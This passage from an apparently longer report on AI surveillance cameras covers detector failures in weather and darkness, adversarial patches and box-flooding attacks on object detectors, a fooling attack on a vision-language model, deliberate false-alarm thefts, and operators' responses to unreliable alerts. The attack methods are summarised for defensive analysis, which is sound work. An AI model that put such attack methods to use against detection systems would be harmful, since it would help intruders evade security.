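The clearest recent measurements of how weather and darkness affect detectors come from driving. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 pictures of roads on clear days, then tested them, without further training, on pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives results for YOLO11m, which had the best clear-weather score. The overall score is again mAP, here on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

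| Condition | Overall score | Hit rate for people | Precision for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.68 | 55% | 75% |
| Fog | 0.69 | 45% | 72% |
| Rain | 0.52 | 42% | 72% |
| Snow | 0.52 | 47% | 81% |
| Night | 0.32 | 36% | 74% |

Night was the worst condition for all five detectors, cutting their overall scores by 50% to 63%. Part of the drop may come from switching to a second collection of pictures, which had no clear-weather test, but the good overall result in fog suggests that the switch had little effect.

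Darkness made detectors miss many more people but hardly changed the precision of person detections. That could be dangerous in a security system, because alerts would be about as reliable as before and the operator would have no sign that the camera was missing more people.

Precision for trucks fell from 67% by day to 13% at night. The published figures imply that this was largely because trucks were so rare at night, with only 22 in the night pictures, and that false truck detections fell from about 18 per 100 pictures to about 7. Darkness did produce more false detections in other cases. With Faster R-CNN, an older design, false car detections rose from about 10 per picture to about 13.

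Bad conditions can also make a detector's scores a less reliable guide to whether its detections are correct. Mahin and colleagues measured the average gap between a detector's scores and the share of its detections that were correct. The gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition for the three YOLO detectors, but for Faster R-CNN it grew from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain. A score threshold chosen in dry weather may therefore let through a different mix of real and false detections in rain.

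Other tests alter the pictures artificially, so that the scene stays the same and only the damage varies. *OD-VIRAT* applied noise, motion blur, snow and distortion to surveillance footage, each at five levels of severity. When a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the object by at least half, the best detector's score fell from 93.3 to 62.8 on average. Under a stricter measure, its score fell from 97.5 to 87.0 for large objects and from 64.9 to 30.7 for small ones. A dirty lens is therefore likely to impair detection of a distant figure at a fence much more than detection of somebody close to the camera.

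Newer detectors also get worse as images become more damaged. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four recent ones, including YOLOv11, and all of them declined steadily. In *AegisBench* (2026), which tests software that searches for missing people from the air, three detectors lost at most 11% of their hit rate in rain but all of it in low light.

Detectors sometimes work well in unfamiliar conditions. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes an early version of a wildlife detector that performed very well on snowy pictures from Idaho, even though its training included no automatic-camera pictures with snow. Nobody can predict a site's error rates from a list of differences between its scenes and the training pictures, so somebody has to test the detector there, at night and in bad weather.

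### What deep learning changed

Deep learning has greatly reduced the false alarms that come from mere movement. *Reducing False Alarms in Video Surveillance by Deep Feature Statistical Modeling* (2023) added a neural-network check to older methods that compare each frame with a background. The check improved almost every result on two difficult scenes, a moving escalator and a bottle floating on water. The much simpler method of discarding small detections did not work well. In the Idaho project, the detector saved reviewers from having to look at about 80% of 4.8 million pictures.

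Older causes, such as rain and insects, still trigger false alarms wherever people use plain motion detection. TP-Link updated its advice about both in September 2026.

Object detectors brought back false alarms from stationary objects, which motion detectors had largely avoided. Motion detection ignores a statue because it doesn't move, and many systems gradually absorb anything that stops moving into the background. An intruder who stands still or moves very slowly can therefore go undetected. An object detector that judges each frame separately can still find the motionless intruder, but it can also flag the statue all day. Branches and rocks were already a problem in the Idaho pictures, and *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) reports that MegaDetector still occasionally misclassifies sticks, or boulders that look like tortoise shells.

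The causes of false alarms have also become harder to identify. When an old motion detector reacted to an insect on the glass, anyone who watched the recording could see the cause and clean the glass. After the Kenwood alert, the company and the inspector general could not agree on what the software had reacted to.

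## How false alarms can be caused on purpose

Someone who wants to defeat a camera alert system can hide a real object from the detector or make the detector report something that isn't there. Most research has been on hiding, which causes missed alerts. An attacker who creates false detections is counting on the resulting false alarms to make operators lose patience or look in the wrong place. *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (2019) classifies raising the false positive rate as a denial-of-service attack, meaning one that stops a system from doing its job.

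Thieves have set off ordinary alarms on purpose. There appears to be no documented case, outside experiments, of anyone using an adversarial pattern (an image designed to make a detector err) against a security camera. Such an attack would be easy to overlook because the operator might log it as another false alarm.

### Patterns that create false detections

Anyone with a copy of a detector can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the detector's scores. To make a pattern that the detector labels "person", a program starts with a plain or random square, adjusts the pixels to raise the "person" score, and repeats this many times. The result doesn't have to look like a person to a human.

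A pattern tuned to a single picture usually fails once somebody prints it. Printers change the colors, distance leaves the camera fewer pixels to work with, an oblique angle squashes the shape, and light alters the brightness. Researchers therefore look for a pattern p that maximizes

average of S(t(x, p)) over many x and t

where x is a background scene, t is a simulated change such as rotation or shrinking, and S is the detector's score for the absent object. This makes the pattern hold up better in the real world, but usually also makes it more conspicuous.

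Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 such patterns for *APRICOT*, each designed to make one of three detectors report one of ten kinds of object, including people and suitcases. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patterns in public places. Patterns made for the detector Faster R-CNN caused it to report the intended object in 50% of tests when the researchers inserted them digitally into pictures, but in only 17% of the photographs. The rates for false detections of any kind of object were 89% and 43%. Part of the drop may be due to the patterns' size rather than to printing and lighting, because they filled about 2% of a typical photograph and 5% to 25% of the digital pictures.

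The lower figures matter more for a security camera, because a gun detector doesn't raise an alert about a kite. Square patterns often produced "kite" detections while round ones produced "doughnut", so some of those successes may be due more to the shape of the card than to what was printed on it.

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test, which used live video from a webcam facing shelves of snacks and fruit in a mock shop. Printed patterns made YOLOv5, a widely used detector, detect an absent product in 24.0% of frames for snacks and 44.6% for fruit. Patterns meant to hide a product worked much more often, in 69.1% of frames for snacks and 77.6% for fruit.

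The 24.0% is an average across a few products that the patterns often imitated and others that they almost never did. This variation matters for systems that wait for several detections before raising an alert. If a pattern worked in a random 24% of frames, a system that required at least seven detections in ten frames would raise a false alert in about one of every 370 ten-frame windows. If the pattern worked in a random 80% of frames, the same system would raise a false alert in 88% of windows.

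Attackers do much worse without a copy of the detector. In a digital test, Na and colleagues made patterns using Faster R-CNN and tried them on YOLOv5, which detected the intended product only about 1% of the time. The success rate rose to about 11% for snacks and 21% for fruit when the researchers first trained a substitute detector on YOLOv5's outputs. The secrecy of commercial systems, which Dumitru and Spînu complain about, therefore gives some protection, but less if an attacker can run many pictures through the system and see the results.

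Researchers have also attacked vision-language models, a newer kind of software, using digital images rather than printed patterns. *GHOST* (2025) generated pictures designed to make such a model report an object that wasn't there. The researchers threw out any picture in which one of four ordinary object detectors found the object with a confidence of at least 0.5. The model still reported the object in 22.7% of 1,419 pictures. A camera system that required one of these detectors to agree with the model would have rejected all of these false reports at that confidence level, although an attacker could then try to design pictures that fool both.

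*FrameShield* (2025) describes an attack on anomaly detectors that alters a video to raise the anomaly scores of normal frames and lower those of abnormal ones. An attacker would need access to the video stream, and with that access could probably do damage in simpler ways.

Some of this research is about trust. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, a 2018 paper on patterns placed in the background of a picture, suggested that a traffic-monitoring system could seem untrustworthy if it were made to detect pedestrians who aren't there. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) applies the idea to text moderation. The attack makes a tool that warns of tampering raise false warnings while the main classifier still works correctly, so that human moderators come to distrust the tool. Neither paper shows that false alarms would make security guards distrust a camera system.

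### Defenses against false patterns

Many defenses try to clean the picture before it reaches the detector. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with four earlier ones, SAC, Jedi, NutNet and PAD, on 873 of the APRICOT photographs. The earlier methods try to find the pattern and remove it. DisPatch redraws the whole picture with an image generator, then uses the redrawn version only where it differs most from the original. The table gives the share of photographs in which the pattern still caused a false detection, averaged over three detectors.

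| Defense | Intended object | Any object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 42.4% |
| SAC | 3.0% | 41.1% |
| Jedi | 3.3% | 33.7% |
| NutNet | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| PAD | 1.7% | 33.8% |
| DisPatch | 1.3% | 24.8% |

In the last column, DisPatch's lead over NutNet is about two photographs. Removing a pattern can also cause false detections. PAD painted patterns black, and detectors sometimes marked the black shape as an object. With SAC, one of the three detectors made false detections in 43.7% of the photographs, up from 31.5% with no defense.

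Speed is a bigger obstacle for live cameras. DisPatch needs about a third of a second per picture on a powerful data-center processor, and PAD takes more than a minute, while a camera may produce 25 frames a second. But a system that only has to stop false alarms could clean just the frames that are about to trigger an alert, which would be far fewer. This wouldn't help against attacks that hide an intruder, because a hidden intruder doesn't trigger an alert.

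All three detectors in that comparison are older designs, and a detector that resists one set of printed squares may not resist other attacks. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) call the available defenses fragmented, because a defense that works for a particular pattern or sensor often fails with another camera or at another distance. They suggest checking whether visible-light and thermal cameras disagree. This should catch simple patterns, since a printed "person" gives off no body heat, but researchers have already built heated and infrared patterns.

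### Flooding a detector with candidates

Other attacks are meant to slow the system down. Many detectors first generate a large number of overlapping boxes, then use non-maximum suppression to compare them and keep one per object. Checking every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 200 million for 20,000, so the attacker looks for an image that produces as many boxes as possible.

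*Overload* (2023) used digitally altered pictures to make a detector produce false candidates on a small computer of the kind that processes video near the camera. With one version of YOLOv5, over 90% of the pictures produced more than 20,000 false candidates each, and processing took about 13 times the usual 16 milliseconds. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) found that the same attack increased running time by 1.1 to 13.5 times, depending on the hardware and software, and that detectors trained on attacked pictures could resist the attack.

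A survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, includes two experiments that used projected light against driving systems. One, DetStorm, increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. In the other, SlowPerception, the reported delay averaged 2.5 seconds.

However, an independent retest described in the survey makes flooding look much less practical. Monteuuis and colleagues tried four earlier attacks on 15 YOLO models. An attack made for one version or size of YOLO didn't work on another, and each of three defenses removed the attacks' effect on the number of final detections. They also ran separate timing tests on seven hardware platforms and concluded that no attack could produce enough boxes to cause even a 100-millisecond delay if a graphics processor compared them. They did not test DetStorm,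 whose code wasn't public.

Limiting the number of boxes also helps, but the limit has to come before the comparison step. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to that step and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. A limit on final detections doesn't reduce the work of comparing boxes, as Gu and colleagues point out, though it does reduce the work of later steps. In a security system, a strict limit of this kind could also let high-scoring false detections push a real intruder off the list.

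Some current detectors skip non-maximum suppression. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these detectors, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, but barely slowed them. The flood of detections instead slowed the tracker, the program that follows objects from frame to frame, because it has to match every new detection against every object it is already following.

When an attack changed the picture too slightly for people to notice, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with a common tracker, and every frame still met a 33-millisecond deadline. When the changes were four times as large, the worst combination took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. Limiting how many detections reached the tracker restored most of the speed but discarded some real detections. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector and the ability to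 alter the digital picture.

A half-second delay matters much less to a guard than to a fast-moving car. The danger for a security system is a growing backlog when many cameras share a processor. Suppose 20 cameras each send ten frames a second and each frame takes 4 milliseconds to process, which keeps the processor busy 80% of the time. If an attack makes one camera's frames take 13 times as long, the processor receives 1.28 seconds of work every second, and after a minute alerts from all 20 cameras are about 17 seconds late. Discarding old frames or limiting each camera's processing time would prevent the backlog, but the system would check fewer frames.

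### Setting off the same alarm repeatedly

Someone with no knowledge of machine learning can set off an alarm repeatedly until the guards stop believing it. The best-documented example is the theft of a Picasso, a Mondrian and a sketch from the National Gallery in Athens on January 9, 2012. Boettcher (2012) reports in *Picasso Works Stolen From Greece's Largest Art Museum* that, according to officials, someone had intentionally set off alarms numerous times the day before and guards had disabled at least one. In 2021 police arrested a man who confessed to the theft, and Daily Maverick, a South African news site, likewise reported that the guard had turned off the alarm.

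The Greek public service inspector general's report also described how the burglar or burglars had repeatedly set off an alarm as a diversion, according to Security Magazine's *Serious Security Flaws Blamed for Picasso Heist* (2012). The report listed many other failures. The guards had no job-specific training, some areas were out of camera range, and a strike had reduced the staff. The alarms already tended to ring when nothing was wrong, which the report blamed on dead or missing batteries. A guard who knew this had good reason to blame the equipment again, so the accidental false alarms probably made the deliberate ones more convincing.

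At least one sensor was still on. The only guard on duty told police that an alarm rang shortly before 5 a.m., and chased a thief who dropped a second Mondrian, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Overlapping sensors can therefore limit the damage when somebody switches one off, although this alarm came too late to save the other works.

Burglars sometimes need to cause only one false alarm. In *Burglars Foil Alarm Systems* (2006), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes burglars who cut a closed store's phone lines, waited while police answered the resulting alarm and found nothing, and broke in after the officers left. In *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (2012), he says the Athens theft used a technique he had described in his earlier book *Beyond Fear*. Neither case involved AI cameras.

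In both cases, the alarms counted as false only because whoever responded found nobody. A burglar was interfering with the building, and treating each alarm as an equipment fault hid the attack. A camera that saves a clip at the moment of the alert may show who caused it, even if the room is empty when a guard arrives two minutes later. This helps only if someone keeps watching the clips and investigates when several unexplained alerts come from the same place. If staff have to switch off a faulty sensor, they can post a guard there until it works again.

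## How people respond to alarms that are usually false

An operator who has received many false alarms may not respond to a real one because they don't believe it, have too many alerts to handle, or reasonably decide to put other work first. It is hard to tell afterward which reason applied, because an alert log shows only that nobody responded.

### Three causes of a missed response

In the cry-wolf effect, an operator expects the next alert to be false because most earlier ones were. The effect should grow as precision falls, even if the operator has time to check every alert. It differs from the prevalence effect, in which the operator looks at the images but misses the threat because threats are rare.

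An overloaded operator may believe every alert and still not get to all of them. The workload depends on how many alerts arrive and how long each takes, and real alerts add to it as much as false ones. Suppose 60 alerts an hour arrive at random and one operator needs an average of 45 seconds for each. In the standard queueing model, an alert waits an average of 2 minutes and 15 seconds before the operator starts on it. With a fifth more alerts, or 72 an hour, the average wait triples to 6 minutes and 45 seconds. At 80 an hour, alerts arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the average wait keeps growing.

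Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. Imagine a carer who is helping an unsteady resident to stand when a fall alert arrives from another room. If one alert in 1,000 is real, and leaving the resident would cause a fall one time in 100, checking such alerts would cause ten falls for every one the carer reached sooner. Staying can therefore be right even if the carer believes the alert is worth checking and has no others to deal with.

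A second operator would shorten the queue of alerts, but the alerts would be just as unreliable, so operators might disbelieve them just as often. More vigilance training would not help the carer, who needs a colleague to go and look.

### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system raises an alert, from reliance, which is trusting that nothing is wrong while the system is silent. The distinction comes from Joachim Meyer's work. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) measured both by comparing how readily people called a product faulty with and without the system's advice.

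In theory, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance (acting on alerts), and misses should mainly reduce reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). An operator deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know the system's precision, the share of alerts that are real, and false alarms lower it. While the system is silent, the operator needs to know the negative predictive value, the chance that no threat is present, which depends mainly on misses. A guard whose system raised many false alarms but never missed a threat could doubt every alert and still safely ignore the screens between alerts.

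Camera operators see many more false alarms than misses. At a site with one threat every 100 days, the example detector with a 90% hit rate raises 10 false alarms a day and misses one threat every 1,000 days. That is 10,000 false alarms for every miss, and the operator may never hear about the miss. Operators therefore learn to distrust alerts and to assume there is no threat when the detector raises no alert, even though it misses one threat in ten.

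Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the theory on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in position while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of 80 half-minute trials, the gauge failed by leaving its permitted range, and the student had to press a key when it did. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

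| Alarm | Time to respond to a true alarm | True alarms answered | Students' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (comparable failures) | n/a | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 96% | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 93% | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 100% | 2.61 |

The compliance results fit the theory. Students whose system gave many false alarms took about four times as long to answer a true alarm as those with a perfect system, probably because they checked the gauge first. Students whose system missed most failures answered as quickly as any other group when the alarm sounded.

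Misses reduced reliance, as expected, but so did false alarms. Students in the false-alarm group did worse at the joystick task than those with a perfect alarm, even before any alarm had sounded in a trial. They were apparently watching the gauge while the alarm was silent, although their system never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The frequent interruptions may also have disrupted the joystick task.

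False alarms may be worse than misses only in some conditions. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) points out that most studies that found false alarms to be worse used difficult detection tasks. A study that used obvious errors found that misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust. Müller also cites work by Huegli and colleagues in which an object detector's mistakes reduced people's performance without reducing their trust in it. Asking operators whether they trust a camera system is therefore a poor way to find out whether its errors affect their performance.

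The students who got many false alarms were slower and less accurate, but they still answered 93% of the true alarms. However, 56% of their alarms were true, a far higher share than most camera operators can expect.

### How often people answer unreliable alarms

Shlomo Breznitz, the psychologist who wrote *Cry Wolf* (1983), studied false alarms by threatening participants with an electric shock. Three successive warnings preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most who acted did so as soon as the first warning began, although the instructions allowed them to wait. If camera operators decide this early, past false alarms could determine whether they open the picture at all. However, an operator watching a distant fence is in no personal danger, so fear probably plays a smaller part.

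Later experiments measured how the share of true alarms affects the share that people answer. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

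Probability matching makes poor use of what people know about how often alarms are true, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose 25% of alarms are true, nobody can tell which, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 25% of them is right only 62.5% of the time and still leaves three-quarters of the true alarms unanswered.

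Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of true-alarm rates. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system monitored the quality of the product. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students practiced with feedback and then saw the system's actual error rates, but they could not check the alarms during the experiment.

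In the second half of the experiment, students answered only about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Overload can't explain this difference, because the group with the least reliable alarms received fewer of them than the group with the most reliable. The system's error rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 products for the first group and about 73 for the second.

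The students differed widely, which the averages don't show. Of the 35 students in the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them. The table shows the results of answering only some alarms. Its last two columns are calculations that assume the students chose at random which alarms to answer.

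| Alarms that were true | Alarms that mixed responders answered | Correct decisions at that rate | Correct decisions with the best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| 30% | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 64% | 70% |

In the first two rows, the best fixed rule is to ignore every alarm. Students who did so look like examples of the cry-wolf effect, but they were also setting their priorities reasonably. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the student responded to the alarm or ignored it. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, which earned points too, and students in the groups with less reliable alarms completed more orders.

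The same choice would usually be wrong in security, where a missed threat can do so much more harm than a false alarm that even an alert that is very unlikely to be real is worth checking. But the operator may not personally face those consequences. A guard whose supervisor complains every week about unfinished patrols, and who will probably never see a real gun on camera, has a reason to treat alerts much as the students did.

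None of these experiments used alarms as unreliable as those from many camera systems. If operators matched their response rate to a precision of 1%, they would answer one alert in 100, and they would respond to only 1% of threats even if the detector caught every one. People don't always behave this way. The safety staff at Kenwood still reviewed the alert promptly, but they had a picture to look at, and reviewing alerts was part of their job.

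### When people can check an alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran three more experiments in which students could check an alarm against other data before deciding, bringing the total to 256 participants. Being able to check sharply reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, but the result depended on how much other work the students had.

That is encouraging for camera systems, because an alert usually comes with a picture. The benefit may be smaller when the alert goes to a nurse or receptionist with several other things to do than when it goes to someone whose only job is to review pictures.

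Extra false alarms can accompany better performance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a steering task while a second display showed nearby aircraft and warned of possible collisions. Twelve pilots used a system with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another twelve used one with four false alarms for every miss. The pilots with more false alarms were no slower overall, though they took about a second longer in some conditions. They steered more accurately and were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless ones, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89.

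Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. They suggest that slower responses gave the pilots more time to see how a conflict was developing. Despite their different error ratios, the two systems were also nearly equally believable. With the simple two-state alarm, about 78% of alerts were true in the first system and 72% in the second, while the number of missed conflicts fell from ten to four for every 80 aircraft shown. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying the result to systems whose alerts are true less than half the time.

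Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) found something close to the opposite of a cry-wolf effect in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy participants looked for mines in sonar images while software drew boxes around suspicious objects. The software flagged 12% of the mine-free images in one session and 24% in another, where it missed fewer mines. Before each session, the researchers told half the participants which false positive rate to expect.

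Participants who didn't know the rate became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more false alarms. They seem to have followed the software, although mines were equally common in both sessions. Those who knew the rate hardly changed their behavior and trusted the software more, but being told the rate didn't make them significantly better at finding mines.

A cry-wolf effect was unlikely in this experiment, because 87% of the boxes in one session and 79% in the other marked a real mine. The participants were also novices who received no feedback during the sessions, so they may not have recognized many of the false alarms. But an experienced guard can usually see at once that an alert shows a fox. The experiment does suggest that operators who don't know a system's error rates may accept false alerts as real, which is a different problem from the cry-wolf effect.

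Even fairly reliable warnings can fail to help. In Song and Wolfe (2026), *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, 48 drivers watched short dashcam clips and pressed a key if they saw a hazard that required an immediate response. Half the clips contained one. Warning beeps coincided with a hazard 80% of the time for one group and 50% of the time for the other. The beeps did not make drivers in either group faster or more accurate at detecting hazards than they were without warnings.

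In an earlier experiment by Song and Wolfe, every clip contained a hazard, so no beep was false, and the beeps did speed up responses. The false alarms in the later experiment may explain why its results differed, but the share of clips with hazards also changed. Drivers in the later experiment were already about 93% accurate at locating hazards, which left little room for warnings to help. A guard watching one clear picture might also gain little from an alert, but a guard with 40 screens needs to know which one to look at.

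Experiments have produced different results on how reliable an alarm must be before people use it. Manzey and colleagues describe work by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowed down when only 25% were. In Song and Wolfe's experiment, drivers got no benefit at 80%. The reliability needed probably depends on how well people can do the task unaided and how easily they can check an alarm.

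Feedback also affects how people respond to alarms. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, 80 students sorted faulty products from good ones with the help of an alarm system. Some had a system more accurate than they were but followed its advice too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust and accuracy. A camera operator gets uneven feedback, because checking a false alarm reveals the error immediately, while dismissing a real alert may have no visible consequence. For example, the intruder may leave without taking anything, and the operator will then remember the alert as another false alarm.

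### What air traffic controllers did

The best evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect comes from professionals at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009) studied radar records surrounding 495 alerts that warned controllers two aircraft might come too close. Some earlier accounts had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for aircraft collisions, and the researchers expected to find it in these records.

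Of the 495 alerts, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across control centers. Centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers there responded more slowly. The controllers seem to have ignored mostly alerts that didn't need a response.

The controllers could do this because they had their own view of the traffic. A controller watches the aircraft on radar, knows where each one is going, and can often see a conflict developing. Many had changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. The alert was a second check for them, but for many camera operators it is the first sign that anything has happened. ZeroEyes' reviewers see a blank screen until the software flags something, so they have no earlier view to compare it with.

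A missing response is also hard to interpret in air traffic control. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. If a controller has already turned one of the aircraft, or the alert disappears within seconds, there may be nothing left to do. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), by the same authors, warned that nuisance alerts distract controllers and can desensitize them, but noted that few formal studies had examined the problem.

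When a conflict in the 495 alerts was difficult to visualize, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts. Camera operators may often have a similarly weak independent view, since they can't watch every screen and a blurred still image may not show whether an object is a gun.

The study also provides less evidence about extremely unreliable alarms, because even at the highest false alert rate, 42% of alerts were true. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the team's conference paper, reports that the data came from five facilities, a small number for detecting a modest effect of the false alert rate.

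*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), a later study from Cranfield University in England, examined a much less reliable alarm. It covered every short-term conflict alert from a West African air traffic control system between January and November 2023. Of 315 alerts, 313 (99.4%) were false, though the paper misprints the percentage as 99.9% and 99.99%. In 229 cases, the system treated two position signals from one aircraft as two aircraft on top of each other. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft at all.

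Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. Seven said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many, while the other 19 examined an alert before acknowledging it. Together, the controllers had averaged less than one alert a day, so the burden probably came from interruptions at busy moments rather than from a constant stream.

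No incident followed from any of these alerts, true or false. But only two alerts in 11 months were true, which is too few to estimate how often the controllers would miss one. The controllers also had other alarms that warned of conflicts earlier and more reliably. If a camera site had only one alarm, equally unreliable, and a quarter of its operators suppressed the alerts, a real threat during their shifts could easily go unanswered.

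### Multiplying the hit rate by the response rate

For a threat to get a response through the alert system, the detector has to raise an alert and the operator has to act on it. If R is the share of real alerts that the operator answers in time, then

share of threats answered = H × R

where H is the hit rate. This means that a detector that finds fewer threats can protect a site better.

| Detector | Hit rate | Real alerts answered | Threats answered |
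|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive setting, many false alarms | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Less sensitive setting, few false alarms | 80% | 95% | 76% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the response rate matters. An operator using the more sensitive setting would have to answer 80% of real alerts to do as well as one using the less sensitive setting.

Lowering the alert threshold catches more threats, but the extra alerts can overload the operator so much that they answer fewer threats in time. Suppose a lower threshold raises the hit rate from 80% to 95% but also increases alerts from 60 to 72 an hour for the operator who needs 45 seconds per alert. If an answer is useful only when the operator starts on the alert within three minutes, the queueing model gives a response rate of 72% before the change and 40% after it. The share of threats answered in time falls from 58% to 38%,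 even though the operator believes and checks every alert.

R in the formula is the response rate for real alerts only, which is easy to confuse with the rate for all alerts. An operator who dismisses obvious false alarms may have a low response rate overall but a high one for real threats. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with many false alarms answered 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, or 67% of all alarms. Using 67% as R would make them look much worse than they were. Using the overall rate would also make the air traffic controllers who left more alerts unanswered, but apparently not more true ones, look worse than they were.

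The formula also leaves out threats that the operator notices without an alert. If S is the chance of that happening, and it doesn't depend on whether the alert system works, then

share of threats answered = 1 − (1 − H × R) × (1 − S)

When S is 50%, operators respond to 74% of threats at the more sensitive setting in the table and 88% at the less sensitive one, a gap half as large as when S is zero. In an extreme example from Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm missed most failures still caught about 95% of the ones it missed, because they kept watching the gauge. Controllers watching radar may also have a high S, which would help explain why false alerts did so little harm. For someone looking at a blank screen, S is zero, so the share of threats they respond to depends only on H × R.

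A site can't easily learn its own response rate, R, from experience. The example site with 10 false alarms a day gets one real alert every 111 days. Estimating a response rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 real alerts, or 29 years at that pace. To get an estimate sooner, the site has to stage its own threats.

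## How human verification works and where it fails

At most sites, a person looks at the images behind an alert before anyone goes to the scene. That reviewer can dismiss a real threat or forward a false alarm. Psychologists have studied missed targets for decades, often by having students look for letters on a screen. Forwarded false alarms are easier to find in the news, because they can end with police drawing their guns.

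### Who reviews the alerts

Some vendors, including ZeroEyes, run monitoring centers where analysts review images from many customers. Intersec's *Watching brief* describes such a center for sites with cameras and motion sensors. The operator first checks whether the movement was authorized or harmless, such as an animal crossing the zone. This check might take a minute or two. An apparent break-in can take up to 15 minutes to assess because the operator also consults other camera angles and a site plan.

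Elsewhere the customer's own staff review the alerts. They are more likely to know, for example, that the drama club rehearses on Tuesdays, and they can call someone in the building. But they usually have other work. The three people who reviewed the Kenwood alert on a Monday evening included the school district's executive director of school safety.

Most reviews are short. In IPVM's forum discussion *How Many Camera Views Can Be Effectively Monitored?*, one participant reported that 100 cameras had produced about 3,000 events in a month, which took operators 48 hours to review, or just under a minute per event. The participant also reported that two people were caught and no real events were missed, though operators may never learn that they wrongly dismissed an alert.

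Baltimore County uses both Omnilert's reviewers and its own. The effect of a second reviewer depends on who has the final say. Suppose each reviewer passes on 95% of real alerts and 1% of false ones, and their errors are independent. The table applies these invented rates to the earlier example site, which has ten false alarms a day and one real alert every 111 days.

| Who has to approve an alert | Real alerts passed on | False alarms passed on | Passed-on alerts that are real |
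|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95% | 1 every 10 days | about 1 in 13 |
| Both of two reviewers | 90% | 1 every 1,000 days | about 9 in 10 |
| Either of two reviewers | 99.8% | 1 every 5 days | about 1 in 23 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before calling the police almost eliminates false alarms but misses another 5% of real threats. Letting either reviewer call catches nearly all the real threats but doubles the false alarms. In practice, the same pictures often fool both reviewers, so adding a second one probably changes less than the table suggests.

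### Why reviewers miss rare threats

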